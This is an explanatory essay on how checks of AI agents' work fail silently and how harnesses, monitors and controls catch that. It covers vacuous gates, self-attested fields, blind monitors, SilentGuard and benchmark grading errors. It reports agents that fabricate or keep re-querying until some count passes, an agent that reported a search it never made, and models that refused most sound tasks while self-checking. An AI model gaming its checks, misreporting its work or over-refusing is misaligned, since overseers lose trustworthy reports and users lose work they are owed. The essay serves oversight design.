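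Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the term "vacuity" loosely to all 47 defects. Only the 34 in the first two rows describe a gate that let bad work through, and a gate that rejects sound work has the opposite fault. The tests with mechanically damaged files also covered only 57 of the 69 tasks, so the 47 defects don't show that 47 out of 57 gates, or 47 out of 69, were faulty.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 mechanically damaged files, so the false-accept rate for such damage is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence. The researchers then tested the unchanged gates on new kinds of defect, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. These files were documents with every heading but no text below, and programs in which every function did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 files (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

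The earlier zero came from the same kinds of defect that had guided the repairs, and the 2.2% limit applies only to those kinds. The gates had not got worse. Repeatedly using one control query can mislead an agent in the same way.

Three of the 14 files showed that an earlier repair was incomplete. The researchers had fixed their gate for operating manuals after finding that it accepted headings with nothing under them, but they had not fixed a similar gap in their gates for privacy policies, non-disclosure agreements and data-processing agreements. Emptying the whole file could not reveal this gap, because that also removed the headings, and the gates detected missing headings.

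The 23.3% is not an estimate for other people's checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks, the gates and the rules for planting defects, and they also judged which planted defects were genuine. The lead author founded the company that develops the software. The raw count was 21 accepted files out of 67, and they removed seven after comparing each with its task's requirements. The removals they describe seem fair. For example, one gate forbade fixed delays in a test file, and emptying every function had removed the delays, so the gate was right to pass the file.

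Testers call a planted change that makes no real difference an equivalent mutant. One of the AI agents changed the quantity on an invoice from 50 to 50.0 and labelled this an error, and the gate correctly accepted it. Someone has to settle such cases by reading the requirement, because if testers dismissed every unnoticed change as equivalent, no check would ever appear to miss anything. Redundancy can produce a similar result. Chockler and colleagues describe a system in which two grants follow one request. Removing either grant leaves the property being checked true, so the model checker should still pass the system.

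Occasionally a planted defect keeps a test from finishing, so the test neither passes nor fails. This happened when Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one of their repairs and the program went into an endless loop. They recommend giving each planted defect a time limit and using a separate label for tests that exceed it. They also planted a vacuous test that their scanner for such tests must find every time it runs.

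### When the checked party supplies the answer

A check can prove nothing if the agent being checked supplied the value it reads. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) considers the rule that an agent must not record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. An automatic check could read the record's "customer_consent_logged" field, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would not show whether the customer consented. The paper's method therefore accepts an automatic check only if it reads fields that the surrounding software produces and the agent cannot write.

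Bhardwaj and colleagues call this fault *self-attestation*. A check is self-attested if the checked party can determine the value the check reads, whether or not the property holds. They found three cases in their own software. In one, a test of an installer replaced the user's system with a stand-in that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the test passed while the installer failed on them. In another, the software read a label to record which gate had approved a piece of work, but the gate could set that label itself.

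Checking that the item exists does not help here, because nothing is missing. The planted defects could not expose these cases either, because they changed the files that agents produce, and the fault was in the software that reads and judges those files. Two AI agents found the cases by reviewing the code, and the researchers then reproduced each one by hand. This shows that self-attestation occurs, but not how often.

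The remedy is to take the value from a source that the checked party cannot write to. If an agent reports that it examined 40 records, that number should come from the harness's log of tool calls. Without the log, a reader could be misled like the two models that praised Flynt's agent for a search it had never made.

Suppose an agent checks a company's website to find out whether the company holds a safety certificate. The site may load correctly and the check may pass every positive and negative control, but this shows only that the probe works. The company wrote the answer itself, so the issuing organisation's register is better evidence.

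### Counting what a check examined

An agent can protect an external check in much the same way as it protects a gate. Suppose it has to find out whether a report cites any retracted papers, and its script extracts the references and looks each one up in a database of retractions. The agent should first confirm that there are references to check. If the last entry in the reference list is numbered 38, the script should extract 38 references. The agent should then count how many of them the script looked up, and require at least one before it accepts a pass.

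Requiring at least one item catches an empty list but not a short one. The repaired gate for the accounts is stricter because it lists the original transactions and requires all of them to be present. When the agent knows the right number, as it does with the 38 references, it should require that number. If it has to guess and guesses too high, the check will reject a report that really does have few references.

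Testing only the final answer is not enough. *VReAct* (2026) describes automatic checks on an agent's work, including that an answer is present and that it is not empty. An answer of "0 retracted papers" passes both even if the script looked up nothing. The same system has a more useful optional check, which tests whether the answer appears in something a tool returned, but this can also pass if a faulty tool returned the zero.

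To show that the script can find a retraction, the agent can add a paper known to be retracted to a copy of the report. The agent then has to distinguish several outcomes.

| What happened | What the agent should report |
|---|---|
| The script looked up all 38 references, found no retractions, and flagged the planted paper | Pass, with the number of references |
| The script found that one of the 38 papers had been retracted | Fail, with the reference |
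| The report has no references | Nothing to check |
| The report has 38 references, but the script extracted none | The check did not run |
| The script could look up only 33 of the references and found no retractions | No retractions among 33, and 5 unchecked |
| The script did not flag the planted paper | The check does not work |

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own measurements show what can happen when these outcomes are not kept separate. At one stage, 24 of their gates returned "could not run" when an agent had left a file empty or malformed. The mechanical test used 233 files, including 62 with harmless changes, and 84 of the 233 were affected. The researchers' program left those 84 out of the calculation, which removed the hard cases and made the false-accept rate look perfect.

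Their gates now return one of three verdicts: pass, reject or unable to judge. A gate rejects an empty file if the agent was responsible for producing it, and returns "unable to judge" only if the file belongs to the gate's own reference data. This rule works well for tasks that require a file. It suits external checks less well because a report without references may be acceptable, so a fact-checking agent also needs a separate "nothing to check" verdict.

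Some systems treat a broken check as if it had found no problem. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which tests the actions of an assistant in a car, a check that crashes is ignored so that it cannot block a sound action. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a language model looks for problems in work that one agent hands to another, and an unreadable verdict counts as no warning. Either policy may be reasonable, but "no warnings" can then mean that the work was sound or that the check broke. *Signed but Not Safe* also counts unreadable verdicts separately, so readers can see how many apparent passes were failures of the check. That count matters even more for a check that runs every day, because such a check can keep passing long after its data have stopped arriving.

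## How does a standing monitor go blind, and how is that noticed?

A town council publishes planning notices on a public web page, and an agent checks the page every hour for a new one. One day the site starts to serve a login page at the same address, with status 200. The agent finds no new notice, so it reports "no change". After three weeks it has sent 504 such reports, none of which shows whether the council has published a notice. The agent has become a *blind monitor*, a recurring check that can no longer detect the event it watches for and therefore reports that all is well.

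Someone who runs a query once may question an unexpected zero. But a working monitor usually reports "no change", so when a blind one reports the same thing, its owner has no reason to check it.

An agent that compares the whole page with its previous copy does slightly better, because the text changes when the login page appears. But if it decides that the change is not a notice and stores the login page as its new baseline, it will compare one login page with another from then on.

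| What happens | Why the agent reports "no change" | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials expire, or the site adds a login | The login page contains no notices | A known notice is missing |
| The council moves its notices to another address | The old page stays online but gets no new notices | An unusually long silence |
| A new layout breaks the parser, the code that extracts the notices | The parser finds nothing | The number of extracted notices falls to zero |
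| The site renames the date field | No notice has a date, so none counts as new | Notices without dates |
| The scheduler stops | No check runs, and the last status stays on display | A missing report |
| A cache returns an old copy | The copy is complete but never changes | The copy's date, or a newer notice found by another route |

Checking for a known notice does not reveal that the page has moved or that the monitor is reading a cached copy, because the old notices are still there. A long gap without new notices can help reveal these faults. If notices appear at random, one a week on average, the chance of seeing none for t weeks is e⁻ᵗ, or about 5% for three weeks and 2% for four. Real notices come in bunches and stop for holidays, so the longest gap in the page's history is probably a better limit on how long to wait before suspecting a fault.

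Agent schedulers stop for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic's documentation, a local scheduled task in Claude Code runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with agents on the open-source framework OpenClaw, found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start and that people often had to notice the failure and restart them.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives the most detailed account of such failures in a working system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. One job never ran because nobody had added the line that schedules it. In the longest incident, the operating system blocked backups to an external disk. It also blocked the tools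 that Wu used to investigate, and their empty output went into the record as "normal/empty".

A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught would not have counted as silent. These figures come from one system with an attentive operator, and they exclude failures that nobody has found yet.

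### Alerts on missing data

Website operators had this problem long before agents did. Many of them use Prometheus, an open-source program that regularly collects measurements from servers and stores them as time series. A Prometheus alert rule is a query, and an alert fires for each series it returns. Grafana, whose alerting software works with Prometheus, gives the example of a rule that fires when a region's average response time exceeds two seconds. If a region crashes and stops sending measurements, the query has no response time to compare with the threshold, so it returns nothing and no alert fires.

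The function absent() turns this round. According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, it returns nothing if the series exists and a single element with the value 1 if it does not. An alert on absent() therefore fires when the data are missing. Robust Perception recommends one such rule for each job, for example

`absent(up{job="myjob"})`

with a condition that the data must be missing for 10 minutes. The rule has to name the job because Prometheus has no list of what ought to exist.

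An alert rule that covers a set of series does not fire if only one of them disappears. Grafana suggests a query that finds any region with data in the past 24 hours but none in the past 10 minutes. The query needs no list of regions, but a day after a region fails, that region drops out of the 24-hour window and the alert ends even if nobody has repaired anything.

Grafana's default for a single missing series can also mislead. If an alert is already firing when the data disappear, Grafana keeps it firing for two more evaluations, then returns it to normal and sends a "resolved" notification. An annotation gives the missing series as the reason, but a reader who sees only "resolved" will assume that the region recovered. The default prevents a stream of alarms in systems where servers are added and removed throughout the day.

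For the council page, absent() catches only the stopped scheduler. When the agent gets the login page, it still runs and publishes a count of zero new notices every hour. It should also publish the total number of notices it extracted. If the page normally lists about 40, a rule can fire when that total falls to zero.

### The dead man's switch

An alert about missing data still has to reach someone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a daily backup job that failed because it used the wrong version of a program. The scheduler sent an email about each error, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff found out only after an engineer had deleted the main database by mistake, when they went to fetch a backup and found the storage empty. They restored the data from a copy about six hours old, which an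 engineer had made for an unrelated test.

A *dead man's switch* raises an alarm when an expected message does not arrive. If GitLab had required a message after every successful backup, the first failure would have set off an alarm within about a day. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to build such a switch for Prometheus.

1. Write an alert rule with the query vector(1), which always returns a value, so the alert always fires.
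2. Send that alert every few minutes to a service outside the organisation.
3. Have the service notify someone if the alert does not arrive on time.

A fault anywhere on this route stops the messages. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists bad credentials and firewalls among the likely causes. The outside service is essential because it detects when the messages stop. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a database product that sends its always-firing alert to a receiver that discards it, to avoid noise. If that alert stops, somebody has to notice that it is missing from the list of active alerts.

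An agent can send a similar message after each check, but if it sends one at the end of every run, whatever it found, the message shows only that the scheduler works. MakerKit's tutorial on Claude Code's scheduled tasks likewise warns that a green status means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error. The agent on the council page should send its message only after it finds a known notice. Then the alarm will go off if the agent gets the login page or if the scheduler stops.

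Some agent software instead messages the user only when there is something to report. OpenClaw instructs a scheduled agent with nothing to report to reply with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. This spares the user a message every hour, but the user also hears nothing from an agent that has stopped working. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent saved notes in a file that OpenClaw reserves for these scheduled checks. For the next 13 hours it answered all the user's messages with the acknowledgement, so the user received no replies.

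### Planted test records

A dead man's switch that carries only a fixed signal does not show whether the monitor would detect the event. To test that, operators use *synthetic transactions*, which are scripted imitations of real activity, such as a test order in an online shop. They also plant test records that the monitor has to detect and report. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends one test of the whole route, from the first measurement to the email, rather than separate alerts on each component.

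Stapelberg (2015) describes a small version for a home set-up. Prometheus sends a test alert every day, and a script on an outside service sends an email if the alert is missing. Stapelberg suggests running the script before setting up the test alert, so that the first email shows that the script can detect a missing alert.

The agent cannot post a test notice on the council's website, but it can set back its own record. If the last notice it recorded is number 41, it can run a check as if it had stopped at number 40. To pass, it must report number 41 as new and deliver the report to a test address. This tests the fetch, the parser, the comparison and the delivery. The agent would still pass if the council had abandoned the page.

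Wu requires a planted violation for every new check. One planted violation failed to set off its check, which led to the discovery of 67 checks that had done nothing for months. The software had looked for their code in the wrong field, run an empty program and recorded a pass.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used planted events to test agents on 100 monitoring tasks in imitation web applications, such as reporting when a share reaches a certain price. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, completed 75% of the tasks with a tool that waits for a described change and 68% with one that simply pauses. When the researchers stretched the tasks from 10 minutes to 40, the rates fell to 69% and 56%. Most failures with the pausing tool in the 40-minute tasks came from agents that gave up too early.

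These figures provide little evidence about blindness, because the applications assume the user is already logged in, and no login expires. The waiting tool might well handle an expired login badly. It compares the page with a starting copy about once a second and uses a model to check each new passage only once. The model would classify a login page as not the awaited event, and the tool would then ignore the page until the time limit, when the agent gets another look at the screen.

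### How long a monitor stays blind

Suppose a control runs every T hours and always detects a broken probe. If the probe is equally likely to break at any moment between two controls, it stays blind for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. The last column of the table assumes that the probe works for 60 days on average before it breaks, and that someone repairs it as soon as a control fails.

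| Time between controls | Average time blind | Longest time blind | Share of all time spent blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.8% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 5.5% |

If each control catches the fault only with probability c, it misses (1 − c)/c times on average before it succeeds. The average time blind is then

T/2 + T(1 − c)/c = T(1/c − 1/2).

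If a daily control catches the fault only half the time, the average delay before detection is 36 hours, and the delay has no upper limit. A fault that comes and goes may never be caught. For example, if the site shows the login page only at night, a control run at noon will pass every day.

The hourly agent can improve on this without extra requests by looking for the known notice in every copy of the page it fetches. If the notice is missing, the agent reports a failed check instead of a false "no change".

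When a less frequent control fails, every report since its last pass is in doubt. After the repair, the agent should compare the page with the last notice it saw before that pass. It will then find, though late, any notice that is still on the page, but it will miss any that the council posted and removed in the meantime.

### Alert fatigue

Raising an alarm after every failed control may produce too many alarms. Prometheus advises operators to allow time for at least two full runs of a scheduled job, so a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour gets a limit of 10 hours. Waiting for a second failed control raises the average time blind from T/2 to 3T/2, but it can prevent many false alarms. Suppose an agent checks 200 pages every hour and each control fails by chance 1% of the time. An alarm after every failure would mean 48 false alarms a day. If the failures are independent, requiring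 two in a row cuts this to about one every two days. A site that is down for maintenance may fail both times, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a failure that noise contributed to. Certification authorities issue TLS certificates and record most of them in public logs. Cloudflare runs a monitor that reads these logs and warns customers about unauthorised certificates for their domains. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's own DNS service. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September 2025.

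Cloudflare wrote that it had "failed three times". Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company had not built enough filtering, and its staff could not review so many certificates by hand. Because the alerts were noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare held a legitimate certificate for 1.1.1.1, valid from 2 January 2025, that could have served as a positive control. If someone had expected an alert for it and noticed that none came, they could have found the gap before the last six of the 12 unauthorised certificates were issued.

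Stale controls add to the false alarms. Once the council removes the known notice, the control fails every hour, and the owner may mute it. The agent can prevent this by making the newest notice its control after each successful check.

### Who watches the control?

A control can stop unnoticed, just like the monitor it tests. A watchdog script in Wu's system crashed on badly encoded text and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. The script now updates a file whenever it runs, and an independent job checks the file's age. That job can fail too, but if each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at the same time only 0.01% of the time.

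A monitor often fails together with the system it watches. A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 also took down the infrastructure behind Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour, according to Google's report as reproduced by Ventrata. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* reports that Google plans to keep its monitoring and communications running even when Google Cloud is down.

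Wu's system once lost its message gateway for nine hours, and all three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program logged a warning but notified nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now requires that an alert never depend on the system whose failure it reports. For the agent on the council page, this means running the dead man's switch on a different machine and reaching the owner by a different route.

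Wu also spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would, which has repeatedly turned up more faults than the automatic checks did. The owner of the council monitor can do the same in a minute by opening the page in a browser and comparing its newest notice with the last one the agent reported.

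## Who should act on a failed control, the model or the software around it?

A failed control helps only if it changes the agent's answer. Developers can leave this decision to the model by telling it to be careful, asking it to run its own checks, warning it when a check fails, or allowing it to say that it doesn't know. They can also take the decision away from the model by having the software around it withhold the failed result.

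Dip and colleagues compared these options on a simulated catalogue of 400 records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records matched two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a count. In each faulty run, the catalogue had one silent fault throughout, such as ignoring a filter, joining the conditions with "or" or adding one to the total. Seven open models (anyone can download their weights) did every task twice under each of six faults and twice with no fault.

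| Approach | Wrong count | Right count | No count given | Right count when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Prompt to be cautious | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Model runs the check itself | 56.2% | 14.2% | 29.6% | 76.6% |
| Harness checks and warns | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
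| SilentGuard, which withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

### How SilentGuard works

Dip and colleagues developed the SilentGuard method. In the earlier example, a server ignores the quality filter and returns 120 tumour samples when only 90 passed.

1. If the API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses a name not on the list. Here the name is valid, so the request goes through.
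2. The harness tests the count identity on every condition, using two extra queries for each. The quality condition fails the test.
3. The harness sends the agent's query again and repeats the check. If the new result passes, the agent receives it.
4. If the result fails again, the harness removes the number from the response. It adds a note that the count failed an exact check twice and that the agent should not guess.
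5. The agent can try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If it reports a count that has not passed a check, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

An agent could get around this by dropping the quality condition. A search with only the tumour condition returns 120 and passes its check because the count is correct for that query. The harness therefore accepts a count only if its query had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

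The count identity is an exact check, which should hold on any API that applies its filters correctly. SilentGuard also uses learned checks, based on patterns in fault-free responses, such as a price that is always positive. A learned check can wrongly flag a new response. If the check held in all n examples, the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2) and withholds a result only if that estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. With 50 examples, the estimate is about 1.9%, so the harness leaves the result visible and adds a warning. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52 examples, so these checks only led to warnings, and SilentGuard withheld results only when an exact check failed.

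### Why agents reported counts they had reason to doubt

To find out why warnings did so little, Dip and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each result was trustworthy. Without the results of the extra queries, the judge had no evidence of these faults, which don't show in the response alone. Agents then gave a wrong count in 71.7% of runs when the judge only advised them, and in 70.8% when the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged. When the judge was also shown that the counts did not add up, blocking cut wrong counts to 6.1% of runs, but with advice alone the rate was still 71.2%.

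With that evidence, the judge flagged a result in 82.4% of the faulty runs. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Agents had not simply overlooked the problem. In a test of an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default. The tasks probably encouraged this, since they told the agent to return a count in a fixed form. When agents had received a warning, adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, although one model still gave a wrong count 59% of the time. The cautious prompt in the table gives the same permission without a check, and it changed almost nothing. Agents needed both evidence that the count was wrong and a way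 to answer without giving a count.

The scoring is strict, because a wrong count with a caveat is still wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, also accepts an answer that clearly labels the parts that can't be verified because a tool failed. Some of the warned agents' answers might pass by that standard. But a caveat is easily lost when someone copies the number into a report.

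Hiding the failed count also matters. In one version, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept sending queries until a different one passed, then reported its count. This behavior accounted for 130 of the 266 wrong answers, compared with 13 of 52 under SilentGuard.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and action when a search tool returned irrelevant paragraphs. The prompt told agents to answer after five useless results in a row, but they followed this rule only partly. Showing three of the models a running count of useless results did not make them stop in response either. When the harness enforced the rule by removing every action except answering, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The models themselves judged which results were useless, so the harness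 only had to act on their judgements. Some smaller models did as well or better when the prompt instead told them how many steps they had.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt can work well when the fault is visible in the response. Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to begin its answer with a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. They fell only to 6.5% when the prompt included an instruction to verify the response but didn't name a way to report failure. The researchers also examined standard prompts from nine agent frameworks, and none covers what to do when a tool fails.

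Every response in this test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfect. The test therefore does not show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The status line is still useful because software can read it. Models that left it out fabricated nearly half of those answers, so a harness could reasonably refuse any answer without a status line.

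A prompt cannot help an agent see a fault that doesn't show in the response it receives. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication across all faults fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%.

In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, the best place for the instruction depended on the model. On one set of unanswerable questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 15.6% of the time when it received irrelevant passages, and 17.5% when a warning came with them. The rate rose to 34.2% when the tool withheld the passages and explained why, and to 69.6% when it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Such messages had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An instruction in the system prompt worked better on them, but raised the rate at which they declined only from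 1.4% to 17.3%.

These refusals relied on the researchers knowing which questions had no answer in the index. When a language model had to judge this from the passages, its mistakes made the tool also refuse 28% of answerable questions in one set and 36% in the other.

### Stronger models and self-checking

Dip and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, which newer models have since overtaken. The first three rows show wrong answers under silent faults, and the last shows the models' average accuracy when there was no fault.

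| | No guard | Model runs the check | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong | 89.4% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong | 62.3% | 3.9% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, wrong | 59.0% | 6.9% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
| All three, right when there was no fault | 92.1% | 20.4% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 98.1% |

Sol reported the most wrong counts without a guard but responded best to a warning, while Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. A developer who relied on warnings would have to retest them with each new model.

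For self-checking, the prompt described the check that SilentGuard runs and told the model either to run it before reporting a count or to answer that the count could not be determined. Wrong answers fell from an average of 70.2% to 4.5%. But accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that the models mostly declined to answer whether or not anything was wrong. The reason is unclear because company policy bars the release of the logs. The procedure may have been too long for the models, or they may have chosen the safer of the two permitted answers.

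The open models gave more right answers on fault-free tasks than the GPT-5.6 models did when checking themselves, but still reported a wrong count in 56.2% of faulty runs. Self-checking also used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than SilentGuard, about 12,400 per faulty run against 9,100. These results are a good reason to have the harness run routine controls, although the agent may still have to suggest which known record to look for.

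### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Under faults, right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost right answers probably came from one fault, in which the server ignores "not". That fault breaks the harness's extra queries but not the agent's own, so the harness withheld correct counts.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, an unguarded agent averages 0.164 − 0.740λ on faulty tasks, and SilentGuard averages 0.024 − 0.017λ. SilentGuard scores higher when λ is above about 0.2, which means a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. That seems true of most fact-checking. If a quarter of all tasks were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while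 an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

The 1.7% figure also covers only faults that the count identity can usually detect. After fixing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right counts from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong counts came from cases where the check did not fail. Under one new fault, in which the server sometimes skipped records when moving between pages, 27 of the 36 counts were right, but SilentGuard withheld all 36.

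The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by another route and releases the new count if that route passes its own check. On the original six faults, this gave the right count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%, which is far more useful than an agent that almost never answers. On the new faults, it gave 79 right counts and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified. In 34 of those 49 cases, part of the database had not responded in time, and every route was missing the same records. The "verified" label makes such errors worse because a user would have no reason to doubt the count.

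Repeating every request works better than SilentGuard when a fault clears quickly. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks built by other researchers, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with a one-time silent fault when the harness sent every request twice and used the second response, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. SilentGuard had only learned checks on this benchmark, and it repeats a call only when a check fails, so it misses faults that blind repetition would clear. Repetition did not help with the lasting faults in the catalogue, where 74.4% of answers were still wrong. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages, on average 2.36 times per run. Repeating requests is safer for an agent that only looks things up.

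A user can still get an answer after the harness withholds a result. In a test on nine real research APIs, agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from comparing filter names with the published list, and that check did just as well alone. The harness rejected the wrong name and returned the permitted ones, so the agent could correct its query.

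### Advice that leaves the choice to the agent

Panthi and Abdelfattah, in *Outcome Monitors*, argue that the software should advise the agent. Their software learns patterns from fault-free runs, such as which values a field can take. When a result breaks a pattern, the software adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools that could do the same job. The agent still sees the result and can ignore the note. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of their runs without the notes and 28.1% with them.

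The list of tools seems to account for most of the gain. In a separate test, the software attached a generic warning to every result. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 with the warning and the list. An agent told that a result is doubtful may do little better unless it also learns what to try next.

Advice can also do harm. On tasks without faults, the notes helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail. In another test, someone who had not seen the learned patterns designed faults based on real incidents. The software detected only about 46% of them, and agents completed no more tasks than before. It caught 25 of 30 faults that produced an implausible value, but only 6 of 27 that changed text but left it plausible.

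This explains why the method left 72.2% of answers wrong in the catalogue, where the learned patterns flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs. ToolMaze also offers agents alternative tools, whereas the catalogue had no other source for the number.

Kaynar and colleagues use a second language model to supervise the agent. After an error appears, it reviews each step and may send a correction. Before the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved rows. The supervising model then checks only whether the agent answered the question it was asked. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

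Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the gain may come from its help with the task. An earlier version used a language model to judge whether each answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to right ones. When objections are this unreliable, it is safer to let the agent revise its answer than to block the answer.

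The supervisor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the supervisor never acted, because no error had appeared. The final check also helped little, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

These results support having the harness withhold a search result when there is strong evidence that the search failed, and only advise the model when the evidence is weak. A failed positive control can be weak evidence, because the known record may no longer exist. But if the harness has just fetched that record by its ID and confirmed that it meets the filter, the search has almost certainly missed it. The harness can then replace the zero result with an explicit error and suggest another way to search. Neither SilentGuard nor the two advisory systems used known records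 this way, so the effect on agents' answers is untested.

### Fixing the description of the tool

An API provider can also prevent the failure at the source. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a machine-readable list of department terms cut silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89, with no change to the vendor's service or the models.

The list shows the model the accepted terms before it writes the query, and it lets a validator reject any other term. The validator is still necessary, because 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside the list. The list also stopped models from searching for "used" cars when the user wanted certified pre-owned ones, which happened in 23 of 179 calls without the list and in none of 176 with it.

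Not every filter needs such a list. It made little difference when the description already gave all the accepted terms. Models used language codes such as "en" and "fr" correctly without documentation because the codes are a widely known standard.

Li and colleagues also advise tool developers to expose fewer parameters. When the people-search tool exposed all twenty, two models always filled in a field whose value they could not have known. A typical task needed three parameters, but the average call contained 5.4.

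All 88 failures involve one filter, which the researchers chose because its vocabulary was largely hidden. The failures therefore do not show how much a list of accepted values would improve a typical API. The vendor is best placed to write the list, because one pieced together by outsiders may be incomplete, and a validator that enforced it would then reject valid searches. Even a complete list would not fix other faults, such as an out-of-date index or a server that ignores a correctly written filter.

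## Which controls does a test of tool-using agents need?

A test of whether an agent can do a task is also a probe, and its software, like a search, can fail without an error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports such a failure on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents. One of HAL's tests is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings in a database for a customer played by a language model. HAL ran nine models in two harnesses, one written for τ-bench and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general harness scored 13 points lower, so a reader could conclude that using a general harness makes agents less accurate.

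The gap arose because the grader runs only after the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general harness often sent one last message and exited instead, so the grader scored only 51% of its conversations, against 98% for the other harness. HAL recorded the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a notice, but have not changed the published scores.

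A similar fault nearly produced a false finding in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which trained a program to decide when an agent should act and when it should hand over to a person. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the program handed over at all 6,771 decisions, as if it had learned nothing. But the researchers had cut the conversations short, so only handing over ended one normally, and the evaluator scores only conversations that end normally.

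Liu recommends printing the share of graded runs next to every score. "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers at once.

### An agent that does nothing

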